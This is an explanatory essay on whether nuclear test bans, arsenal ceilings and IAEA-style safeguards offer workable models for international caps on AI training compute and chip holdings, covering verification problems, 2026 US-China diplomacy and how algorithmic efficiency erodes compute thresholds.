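# Where the nuclear analogy fails for AI limits: copyable weights, faint training signatures and chips that serve two uses

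## Nuclear test bans, arsenal ceilings and their proposed AI counterparts

Frontier AI models are the most capable AI systems of their time, and a small number of companies, most of them American or Chinese, build them with enormous amounts of computing power. Some researchers want governments to agree on limits to that computing power, and they often base their proposals on two kinds of nuclear arms control. A test ban forbids the explosion of nuclear devices. Its AI counterpart would limit the size of any one training run, the computation that produces a model. An arsenal ceiling limits a stock of weapons, such as the long-range missiles that a country keeps ready to fire. Its AI counterpart would limit how many AI chips a country or company may hold.

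Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, sorts nuclear treaties into test bans, treaties that limited the arsenals of the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia), and nonproliferation treaties, which commit all but ten states to not acquiring nuclear weapons. Test bans and arsenal ceilings are closer to the situation of the United States and China, because they constrain states that already have the weapons, and both countries already have advanced AI and are competing over it.

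### What a nuclear test is for and what the test treaties forbid

A nuclear test is an experimental explosion. Weapon designers use it to find out whether a new design works and how much energy it releases, which is called its yield. They measure yield in kilotons, each equal to the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT. Governments have also tested to check existing weapons, to study what blast and radiation do to equipment, and to show rivals that they have a working bomb. A country can build a crude weapon without testing it, as the United States did with the uranium bomb it dropped on Hiroshima in 1945. Deploying an advanced new warhead without testing it is much riskier. A test ban therefore works indirectly, by making new weapons harder to develop while leaving existing ones in place.

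In 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the first of the test treaties, the Partial Test Ban Treaty, also called the Limited Test Ban Treaty. *The Containment of Underground Nuclear Explosions* describes it as banning nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and underwater, and restricting the release of radiation into the atmosphere. Underground tests of any size remained legal, so the superpowers moved their testing underground.

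A size limit followed in July 1974, when the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits underground weapons tests above 150 kilotons. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2017), that is roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb but far below the largest earlier tests: 15,000 kilotons for the American Castle Bravo test of 1954 and about 50,000 for the Soviet Tsar Bomba of 1961. The limit still mattered militarily, because both countries had run many tests above 150 kilotons in the 1960s. According to the Federation of American Scientists' page *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, the treaty reduced the explosive force of the new warheads that either side could test.

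Bringing the treaty into force took much longer than negotiating it. The State Department's *Telegram 171545 From the Department of State to All Diplomatic Posts* gave 31 March 1976 as the date from which the ban would apply, once the two countries had ratified, but they did not ratify until December 1990. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, they first had to agree on how each would measure the other's explosions, which they did through joint experiments in which experts from each country assessed the other's methods.

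The 1974 treaty also left a gap because it covered only weapons tests, and both governments then had programs to use nuclear explosions for civil engineering, such as excavation. According to the State Department cable, commentators abroad said that treating these blasts separately seemed to recognize a difference between a weapon and a peaceful explosive. There is hardly any physical difference, since a device that can dig a canal can also destroy a city. In 1976 the two countries signed a companion agreement, the Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty, which applied the same 150-kiloton limit to individual civil explosions, so a party would have gained nothing by relabeling a large weapons test as engineering work.

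The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions anywhere on Earth, for military or peaceful purposes, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)*. Diplomats negotiated it in the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which decides by consensus, but the talks ended in August 1996 without unanimity. The UN General Assembly then adopted the text by a vote on 10 September, a route that Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later* (2026) describes as unusual for a disarmament treaty.

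The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has still not entered into force after thirty years. It requires ratification by 44 named states, and The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reports that nine of those ratifications are missing. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023 to "mirror" the American position, according to the Arms Control Association, a Washington research and advocacy group. Support elsewhere is nearly universal. In all, 187 states have signed, and the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026) reports 179 ratifications after a recent addition.

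The largest nuclear powers have kept a voluntary testing moratorium since the 1990s in place of a binding ban, and a worldwide network of sensor stations monitors for explosions. According to Kommersant, even the moratorium is in doubt under the present US administration. Peace and Health Blog holds that every signatory complies with the treaty, but this is disputed. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that Washington alleges China has resumed testing, and that officials of the two countries met quietly during 2026 to discuss the allegation.

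### What the arsenal ceilings limited

A test ban does not limit how many weapons a country may keep. The ceilings came from separate negotiations between Washington and Moscow, which began in 1969 with the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). "Strategic" weapons are long-range weapons that either country could use to strike the other's homeland. A warhead is the part that explodes, a delivery vehicle is the missile or bomber that carries it, and a launcher is the silo or submarine tube from which a missile is fired.

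| Agreement | Signed | What it limited | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I Interim Agreement | 1972 | Launchers for long-range missiles on land (frozen) and on submarines (capped) | Five-year term, to 1977 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 1972 | Defenses against missiles: at most 100 interceptors per site, at two sites and later one | US withdrawal in 2002 |
| SALT II | 1979 | 2,400 strategic launchers and heavy bombers for each side, falling to 2,250 | Never in force |
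| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | 1987 | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | US withdrawal in 2019 |
| START I | 1991 | 1,600 delivery vehicles and 6,000 warheads for each side | Expiry in 2009 |
| Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty | 2002 | 1,700 to 2,200 deployed strategic warheads for each side | Replacement by New START in 2011 |
| New START | 2010 | 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers for each side | Expiry in February 2026 |

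The SALT agreements counted mainly launchers, which satellites can see. Later treaties also counted warheads, and because these are hidden from satellites, START I and New START included declarations and inspections.

Violations of a ceiling also last longer than violations of a test ban. A banned test is a complete violation as soon as the device explodes, but a country with too many missiles is in breach for as long as it keeps them. The other side therefore has months or years to notice, and the offender can return to compliance by destroying the surplus.

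New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 with no successor. Perry World House, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, names two main obstacles to extending it: Russia's war in Ukraine and American worry that the US arsenal might be too small given China's nuclear buildup.

### How companies make and run a frontier model

The AI models at issue are mostly large language models and their relatives. Such a model is a very long calculation whose behavior depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters. The weights start out random, and the model's output is gibberish. During training, software feeds the model text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model predicts each next token. The software measures the prediction error, calculates which way to move each weight to reduce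 it, and adjusts all the weights slightly. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. The whole process is called a training run, and it produces the final weights, which the developer stores as a file.

Developers then train the existing model further, which is called post-training. In fine-tuning, they train it on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as good answers to questions. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Using the finished model is called inference. The weights stay fixed, and the model responds to a user's text by producing output token by token. Inference generates every chatbot reply and every step an AI agent takes.

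The usual measure for all this work is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one arithmetic operation such as a single addition or multiplication. The total for a training run is its training compute. A rule of thumb that researchers at OpenAI set out in 2020 gives a good estimate:

C = 6ND

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of FLOP per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about 2 FLOP, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to correct the weights takes about 4 more.

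Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta released in 2024 together with its training figures, serves as an example. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

C = 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Inference needs only the prediction step, so it takes about 2N FLOP per token. For the same model, a 1,000-token reply takes roughly 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. The training run therefore used as much compute as about 47 billion such replies, a total that a popular service with hundreds of millions of users can reach.

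Many recent models activate only some of their parameters for each token, so for them N in the formula has to count only the active parameters. The formula fits reinforcement learning badly, because the model generates many attempts before any weights are changed, and generating them is the same kind of computation as inference.

Companies do this work on specialized chips, chiefly graphics processors and similar accelerators. A common reference point is the Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022. It can perform almost 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in the number format usual for training, though in a large run perhaps 40% of that is useful work. Because chips differ widely in speed, analysts count them in H100-equivalents. A chip with twice the capacity of an H100 counts as two. A single chip would take too long to train a frontier model, so developers link thousands of them by a fast network into a cluster,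 which fills part or all of a data center. Meta used up to 16,000 H100s for the Llama run. At 40% of peak speed, a cluster of that size needs a little under ten weeks to perform 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

### The event cap and the hardware ceiling

An event cap would forbid any single training run above a set amount of compute. A hardware ceiling would limit how many AI chips, or how much chip capacity, a party could hold or link in one cluster.

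An event cap resembles the treaty of 1974 more than the test ban of 1996, though people mention it alongside the latter, because it permits every run below the line. The Llama run would have violated a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP but fallen well below one of 10²⁶. Baker sketches a milder version in which a run above some high threshold needs advance approval from an independent safety auditor.

A hardware ceiling slows large training runs but doesn't prevent them. Training compute is chip capacity multiplied by time, so a party with a tenth of Meta's cluster could still have finished the same run in a little under two years. Prohibiting such runs also requires a cap on training compute, and without the ceiling, parties could keep the hardware to break that cap quickly.

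Neither rule is of much use if nobody can check compliance. Baker finds the nuclear record encouraging and concludes that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties of verifying rules on large-scale AI training would shrink to a level that states have already managed in arms control. The preparation is substantial. It includes ways to inspect chips without exposing their users' secrets, which still required research in 2023, and an initial verification system that governments could tighten later. The conclusion also relies on a similarity between nuclear technology and AI that is in question in four respects.

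- A training run leaves behind a file of weights that its holder can copy and use again without repeating the run.
- A training run gives off no known physical signature, meaning heat, power draw, vibration or some other outward trace, that identifies it from afar as an explosion's shock wave identifies a nuclear test.
- The chips that train models are the same chips that run AI services for customers.
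- A compute threshold loses meaning as algorithmic efficiency improves, that is, as developers need less compute to reach a given capability, whereas a kiloton stays a kiloton.

### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

No international limit on training compute or AI chips is in force, and no governments are known to be negotiating one. But the United States and China are talking about AI, and their presidents have taken part since September.

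When Xi Jinping visited the White House that month, the two governments agreed to set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of what the Trump administration calls "super intelligence", along with a channel for notifying each other of AI incidents. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, points out that these arrangements would not restrain either country's AI development and include no means of enforcement or verification. She classes them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other, rather than arms control. In a speech on 10 November, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and to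 alert each other directly to serious incidents. A shared understanding of how to test models might one day help treaty drafters, but it does not limit what anyone may train.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI always under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump said afterwards that they had agreed AI guardrails were good, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that on the same day he told the assembled Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle the technology. Trump's two remarks are compatible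 if by guardrails he meant bilateral understandings about use, but they make a multilateral compute limit unlikely while he is in office.

The most concrete result concerned weapons. Bessent said on 20 November that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, in an interview covered by AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He added that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. That same week the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centers where Chinese customers rent computing power. Such export controls are the closest existing equivalent to a hardware ceiling, but they are very different from a treaty because one country imposes them on another to stay ahead and accepts no limit on its own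 stock of chips.

Nuclear diplomacy currently offers little to build on. At the first three-way summit of the largest nuclear powers, held in Shenzhen, Vladimir Putin, Trump and Xi announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. The Arms Control Association notes that their statement laid out no steps toward limiting arsenals, and Reuters reports that it gave no time frame. China has long refused to negotiate until the United States and Russia make deep cuts. Xi did not repeat that condition in his remarks before the meeting, which may or may not be a small opening.

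Perry World House sees more promise in agreements on the use of AI in nuclear forces. It argues that the speed of AI progress is a smaller obstacle to such agreements than people suppose, because militaries adopt new technology slowly. That reasoning is plausible for weapons already in service, but it doesn't apply to training limits. These have to regulate development itself, where no slow-moving organization delays the effect of a new technique.

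Trump and Xi are next due to meet in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where AsiaOne expects them to discuss tariffs.

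## Checking what a nuclear precedent assumes before borrowing it

Nuclear treaty provisions worked partly because of physical facts that their texts may never mention. Uranium is radioactive, missile silos are large and can't be moved, and nuclear explosions shake the ground. Someone who copies a provision into an AI treaty can't take such facts for granted. The safe way to borrow is to take one provision at a time, list the facts it relied on, and check whether each also holds for training runs, weights or chips.

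If one of the precedent's assumptions does not hold for AI, another method may be able to make up for it, as inspections did for warheads that satellites could not detect. If nothing can, the drafter should leave the provision out, even if it worked well in nuclear treaties.

### A test ban as a worked example

A ban on nuclear tests above a certain size works only if four things are true.

A nuclear test ban depends on other countries being able to tell that a test has happened, and an AI training run gives off no known equivalent of the signals they use. An underground explosion sends waves through the earth that distant seismic stations record, and analysts work out the location from the arrival times, as they do for an earthquake. The network for the 1996 treaty, with about 300 planned stations, also records sound in the oceans and the atmosphere and samples the air for radioactive particles.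 According to Baker, it detected all six of North Korea's known tests.

Monitors also have to measure the explosion. Stronger seismic waves mean a larger yield, but the same yield shakes the ground more in some kinds of rock than in others, which is one reason the superpowers needed joint experiments before they ratified the 150-kiloton limit. The compute in a training run is easy to calculate from the number of parameters and tokens, or from records of chip use. But all of this information is in the developer's systems, so an outsider needs either access or honest reports.

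The limit has to keep its meaning over the years, which a limit in kilotons does and a limit in FLOP does not.

Finally, a test ban works only if there is time to respond after a violation. Sensors register a test only once it is over, and the test bans never included a way to stop one in progress. That was tolerable because a country with a proven design still has to build warheads and the missiles to carry them, and meanwhile its rivals can impose sanctions or resume their own testing. A training run, by contrast, produces a finished model, and its developer can put it to work and copy the weights to other sites the same day.

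An event cap therefore can't rely on detecting violations from a distance and reacting afterwards, as the test bans mainly did. Inspectors or monitoring equipment would have to be in place before a large run starts, and somebody would have to revise the threshold as algorithms improve.

### What the nuclear record shows

Nuclear treaties are still the best source of precedents because other fields have less experience with verification. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that the Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification and that states have notoriously violated it. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand an inspection of a suspect site, but no such inspection has taken place.

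Baker's study examines how well states checked compliance with test bans, arsenal limits and nonproliferation treaties. For each type of agreement, the strongest widely used verification system has had no known major failure, although weaker earlier systems had such failures.

The worst failures were in nonproliferation. In the early 1970s, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programs, began checking states' accounts of their nuclear material at declared facilities, which are sites a state has reported and opened to inspection. No state is known to have tried to divert a bomb's worth of material from one of these. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria built secret facilities instead, and the inspectors had little authority to look for them. Iraq came close to a bomb, working partly in buildings next to those the inspectors visited, and the agency learned how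 close only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War. More than 130 states have since accepted an Additional Protocol, an agreement that lets inspectors visit almost any location and take samples.

Baker cites experts who say, though they offer little evidence, that negotiators left this gap because they believed that intelligence agencies would find and report secret plants, and that most states could not master the whole process of making nuclear fuel by themselves. The first belief proved wrong in Iraq, and the second stopped being true as the technology spread. Since the negotiators misjudged the facts behind their own provision, a drafter who borrows it for another technology has even more reason to check what it assumes.

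The good record of the stronger systems is also less conclusive than it sounds, because few states have tried to cheat under them. Iran is the only state known to have pursued a weapon while under an Additional Protocol. Inspectors found unexplained uranium particles at three sites there but could not establish what had happened. The American-Russian treaties with extensive inspections led to one allegation of serious secret cheating, over a Russian missile that the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned. Most observers think neither side ever tried the worst violation, keeping a long-range force far above the limits. The inspections may have deterred them, or they may not have wanted a larger force.

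Baker takes each obstacle that seems likely for AI, such as fear of espionage or the cost of inspections, and looks for a nuclear system that overcame one at least as bad. For example, Washington and Moscow told each other where their nuclear missile bases were and let inspectors count warheads under soft covers that hid their technical details. This is good evidence about what governments will tolerate, but much weaker evidence about whether the checks would work on computers. On that point, the argument depends on unfinished research into chips with built-in mechanisms, such as an activity log that reveals tampering.

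An appendix to the study compares uranium with AI chips. Both have legitimate uses, so possession alone doesn't prove misuse. Inspectors can keep accounts of both by comparing what a state reports with what is on its sites. Chips have an advantage because a few companies dominate the supply chain for the most advanced ones, while uranium and the plants that process it are more widely spread.

Chips have no counterpart to environmental sampling, in which inspectors collect the tiny particles that enrichment scatters. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) finds that inspectors at a nuclear plant can tell reactor fuel from bomb material by measuring how far the uranium is enriched, but in a data center they would find no physical trace that separates permitted from forbidden computation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that nuclear material is detectable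 at borders because it is radioactive, and chips are not. Accounting matters more for chips than it did for uranium because inspectors have fewer independent ways to catch what the accounts leave out.

Limiting what models can do would be harder still. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can validate against objective standards, and that there is no comparable way to detect an AI system's harmful effects before they occur. This is one argument for limiting chips and FLOP, which can at least be counted.

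### Safeguards and arms control verification

People outside the nuclear field also tend to confuse two kinds of checking. Panda and McKeon (2026), who have long experience of nuclear policy, observe in *Trust, but P(verify)* that AI writers move freely between the IAEA's safeguards, which concern activity within a state, and arms control verification, which takes place between states.

| | Safeguards | Arms control verification |
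|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To show that a civilian nuclear program stays civilian | To show that the parties are keeping to limits they negotiated |
| Who checks | The IAEA | Usually the parties themselves, each watching the other |
| Usual methods | Material accounts and regular inspections | Anything from satellites or remote sensors alone to intrusive inspections |
| Typical violation | Diverting nuclear material or refusing safeguards | Testing or deploying something the treaty forbids |

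*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) shows how easily IAEA inspections can be conflated with arms control inspections. In proposing trial inspections of data centers, it mentions IAEA visits to nuclear power plants and, within a few sentences, Soviet objections to inspectors in arms control talks. Those objections are a poor guide to how states regard IAEA visits, because opening military sites to a rival is a much bigger step than opening a power plant to an international agency.

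The forum post *If you can't trust then verify* draws only on arms control. It describes how, for two decades, American inspectors stood outside a Russian missile factory and X-rayed every container big enough to hold a banned missile, while Russian inspectors did the same in Utah. The method worked because a missile can't leave a factory in a small box, an assumption that fails for AI chips, which fit in a suitcase.

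A compute agreement between the United States and China would need elements of both arms control and safeguards. As in arms control, two rivals would accept limits and monitor each other. The daily work would look more like safeguards, because most of the chips would be in commercial data centers doing legitimate work.

Nuclear history has no full precedent for this combination. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires safeguards only of states that have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. The nuclear powers volunteered to accept safeguards at their own commercial plants, which Baker reports helped calm other countries' fears that inspections would put their industries at a disadvantage. But no treaty required the nuclear powers to account for all their nuclear material. An "IAEA for AI" that covered every advanced chip in America and China would therefore subject the two leaders in AI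 to the kind of full accounting that the nuclear system required only of states without nuclear weapons.

Nuclear safeguards do offer a useful way to set targets. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of roughly enough material for one weapon, which it puts at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. For the most sensitive material, it aims for at least a 90% chance of detection. It also schedules inspections every one, three or twelve months, depending on the material, to catch a diversion before the bomb is finished. Critics say faster enrichment has made this timetable too slow. An AI agreement would need its own figures for how many missing chips matter and how soon someone must notice, and these would probably go out of date faster than the nuclear ones.

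### Objections to the analogy itself

Many writers think the nuclear comparison is misleading. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history and lists the usual objections: AI is useful across the whole economy, private companies lead its development, it is hard to detect, and people disagree about its risks. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* cites the first objection in calling AI policy based on the analogy conceptually flawed.

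Hatz replies that much of the literature doesn't need the technologies to be alike. Some authors borrow concepts such as deterrence, and others look for mistakes to avoid. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), for example, draws three warnings from arms control. Researchers can also learn from a nuclear policy that would fail for AI. This is a fair defense of the research, but it helps treaty drafters less, because anyone who copies a provision needs the two cases to be alike, at least in the facts that made the provision work.

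Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, accept one important similarity, that both technologies need scarce physical inputs. Their main objection to the analogy is that a hard line separates peaceful from military nuclear activity, while AI has no such line. The nuclear line is blurrier than they suggest, since the centrifuges that enrich uranium for power plants can be rearranged to enrich it for bombs, but inspectors could measure how far the uranium had been enriched.

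They also point out that little can stop the spread of a model once its developer has released it openly. Panda and Christopher LaRoche, another nuclear specialist, made a related argument in *Foreign Affairs* in 2026, writing that nuclear weapons offer "no comparable analog" to the public release of a capability that anyone can use and improve (quoted in Gibbons, 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*). This objection seems right. No nuclear treaty had to deal with a government or company giving the public working warheads, so drafters have no precedent to borrow for rules on releasing models and would have to start from scratch.

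A more hostile objection comes from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defense think tank. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that arms control works by counting and capping weapons, and that treating AI this way is a category error. The same model can write a legal brief and then a phishing campaign without any change that an inspector could see. In their view, countries compete over chips, factories, talent and electricity, and the United States should deny these to China instead of negotiating. They say the AI model Claude 4.7 largely wrote the section that makes the category-error argument, from ideas developed in conversation with one of them.

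The argument would defeat a treaty that tried to count dangerous models. It is weaker against one that counts chips, because inspectors can count physical objects regardless of how their owners use them. Such a treaty would borrow verification methods from nuclear arms control without treating AI as a weapon or copying Cold War strategy. Nuclear safeguards have applied to a civilian industry with military potential for half a century. Panda and McKeon, who call the wider analogy "troubled", also think verification is one of the areas where it helps. This answer works less well for an event cap, because inspectors would need to know something about how the chips are used.

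Dodge and Hochberg's export controls also depend on knowing where chips go, and they concede that enforcement has gaps. They cite an alleged scheme to disguise the destination of servers sold through Singapore, and Chinese organizations that sought restricted chips through cloud services. The same gaps would weaken a hardware ceiling and hurt the United States more, because it would also be holding back its own industry.

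Their deeper worry is that China would sign an agreement and break it while American companies obeyed. Better verification would address only part of this worry, because it can expose a violation but governments still have to act on it. Dodge and Hochberg point out that the powers that knew Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles did nothing effective to stop it. Panda and McKeon agree that the main obstacles to nuclear verification were political, both at home and abroad. *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026) concludes that governing AI domestically is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks, and should come first.

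## Setting a compute threshold and keeping it meaningful

### Why 150 kilotons could stay fixed

Advances in technology since 1974 have not changed what the 150-kiloton limit in the Threshold Test Ban Treaty means. The limit equals about 6.3 × 10¹⁴ joules, and physics determines what that energy does. The distance at which a blast reaches a given pressure grows with the cube root of the yield, so flattening the same kind of building at twice the distance takes eight times the yield.

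The military value of 150 kilotons did change. Engineers made warheads lighter, which let one missile carry several, and they made missiles more accurate. Analysts often rate a warhead's effectiveness against a hardened target, such as a missile silo, by this ratio:

K = Y^(2/3) / CEP²

Y is the yield, and CEP (circular error probable) is the radius within which half the warheads land. Halving the CEP improves K as much as multiplying the yield by eight. The test limit did not keep bigger warheads out of the arsenal either. The American W88, which entered service at the end of the 1980s, has an estimated yield of 455 kilotons, although its designers could not legally test anything above 150 kilotons.

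A FLOP is as stable a unit as a kiloton, and engineers learn to get more out of the same amount of either, but the gains come faster in AI. If missiles halved their miss distance every ten years, the improvement would be equivalent to about 23% more yield a year, and only against hardened targets. Most estimates for AI training put the gain at the equivalent of at least 100% more compute a year, and it applies to nearly everything a model can do.

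### How a compute threshold decays

A simple formula describes the problem:

C(t) = C₀ / gᵗ

C₀ is the training compute that some capability needs today, C(t) is what it will need after t years, and g is the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency. If g is 3, developers need a third as much compute each year for the same result. The time for the requirement to fall tenfold is ln 10 / ln g. For a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today:

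| Yearly gain g | Years until 10²⁵ FLOP is enough | Years until 10²⁴ FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5.7 | 11.4 |
| 2.1 | 3.1 | 6.2 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 1.3 | 2.6 |

At 40% of peak speed, a cluster of 16,000 H100s, the size Meta used for Llama 3.1, needs about six months to perform 10²⁶ FLOP. A cluster of 1,000 can perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year (g = 3), a project that only the largest companies can afford today would be open to many mid-sized ones in a little over four years. Enforcement also gets harder, and *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that the search for hidden sites fails first.

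Parties that obey the cap also keep advancing. If the compute needed for a given result falls to a third each year (g = 3), then after 4.2 years a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would achieve what takes 10²⁸ FLOP now.

A fixed cap would still greatly slow the growth of effective compute, though it wouldn't stop it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the compute in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. With g = 3, the effective compute behind the best models would grow 15-fold a year, or about 50,000-fold in four years. If a cap stopped the growth in raw compute, effective compute would still grow threefold a year, or 81-fold in four years.

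Diplomacy is slow compared with these rates. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty took sixteen years to ratify. Over that period, even a g of 1.5 compounds to a factor of about 660, so a limit negotiated at 10²⁶ FLOP would enter into force when about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP was enough for the same capability. At g = 3 the factor is 43 million. That extrapolation is too long to believe, but it shows how ineffective a threshold would become without a revision procedure.

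### How researchers estimate the yearly gain

Researchers cannot observe g directly, so they estimate it by comparing how much compute an old training method and a new one need to reach the same performance. They usually measure performance by loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token of unseen text. If the new method needs a hundredth of the compute, its compute-equivalent gain is 100.

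The best-known estimate comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, who analyzed hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that efficiency doubled about every eight months, which gives a g of 2.83 and a total gain of roughly 22,000. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6 for g, also from a 2024 study.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which inventions produced the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency. They took a small transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, replaced its newer components with older ones, and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. The gains also overlapped. The modern transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an older type of network called an LSTM, while multiplying the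 separate gains predicted 21.7 times.

Most of the missing progress seems to depend on scale. When Gundlach and colleagues set a harder performance target, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM rose from 7.9-fold to 29-fold. Extrapolating to 2023 training budgets, they attribute a 352-fold gain to the switch to transformers. A later correction to how developers divide compute between model size and data adds a factor of 3.7. Their reconstruction gives a total gain of 3,360-fold and a g of about 2.1. For runs of only 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain over the whole period may have been as little as 20-fold.

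Efficiency gains would therefore reach small violators more slowly than large developers, so the threshold would remain effective against small violators for longer than the headline figures suggest. If developers need ever larger runs to discover and exploit better methods, a limit on run size would also slow efficiency gains. Gundlach and colleagues likewise write that regulatory limits on compute may substantially slow algorithmic progress.

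A drafter shouldn't rely on this result too heavily, because it depends on extending a curve over several orders of magnitude. The transformers in the study's scaling experiments had at most 29 million parameters, about one fourteen-thousandth as many as Llama 3.1 405B. The study also stops at 2023, leaves out reinforcement learning, and includes no experiments on the choice of training data.

They also show that g depends on the point of comparison. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models, which activate only part of their parameters for each token, improves by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs. Its advantage over ordinary transformers stays at about a factor of two, so its yearly growth by that measure is zero. If a treaty required some body to "adjust for algorithmic progress" without naming a reference method, the parties could dispute how large the adjustment should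 be.

Starting from capability avoids some of this trouble. In one check, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) groups models by capability and identifies those that reached a given level with less compute than any earlier model. This is closer to the information a treaty needs, though the data were too sparse to test whether these efficiency gains depend on scale.

A g between 2 and 3 seems a reasonable planning figure for pretraining, the initial training on a huge body of text, but it may well be too low for the next few years. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them.

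The same discussions often include a much larger number from the research group Epoch AI, which estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. That is the price of using models, which falls with better training methods but also with cheaper chips, more efficient serving, and small models trained to imitate large ones. Putting 13 into the decay formula would predict a tenfold drop in required training compute every eleven months, which the estimates of g do not support.

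### Gains that need no larger pretraining run

The formula covers only the compute needed to train a model to a given level. Developers can also raise capability after pretraining, through post-training or by using more compute each time the model answers.

Reasoning models use both methods. Reinforcement learning teaches an existing model to work through a problem at length before answering. Oxford Martin AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes how this training produced OpenAI's o1, o3 and GPT-5, which improved dramatically in mathematics and software engineering. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning was equivalent to as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. On that estimate, a developer under a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP could match the performance of a conventional model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP.

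The extra compute used at inference is tiny compared with a training run. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* compares more training to better intuition and more inference to slower, more methodical thinking. In the charts that OpenAI published with o1, a hundredfold increase in inference compute raised accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, from roughly 20% to 80%. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, an answer of 100,000 tokens takes only about 8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, or two billionths of the compute in the training run. The total becomes large when millions of people want such answers, so a hardware ceiling would restrain this use to some degree, but a cap on training runs would not.

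In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models back to GPT-3.5. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that the loss barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and reasoning. A rule that froze pretraining at the level of GPT-4 might therefore have allowed most of that progress.

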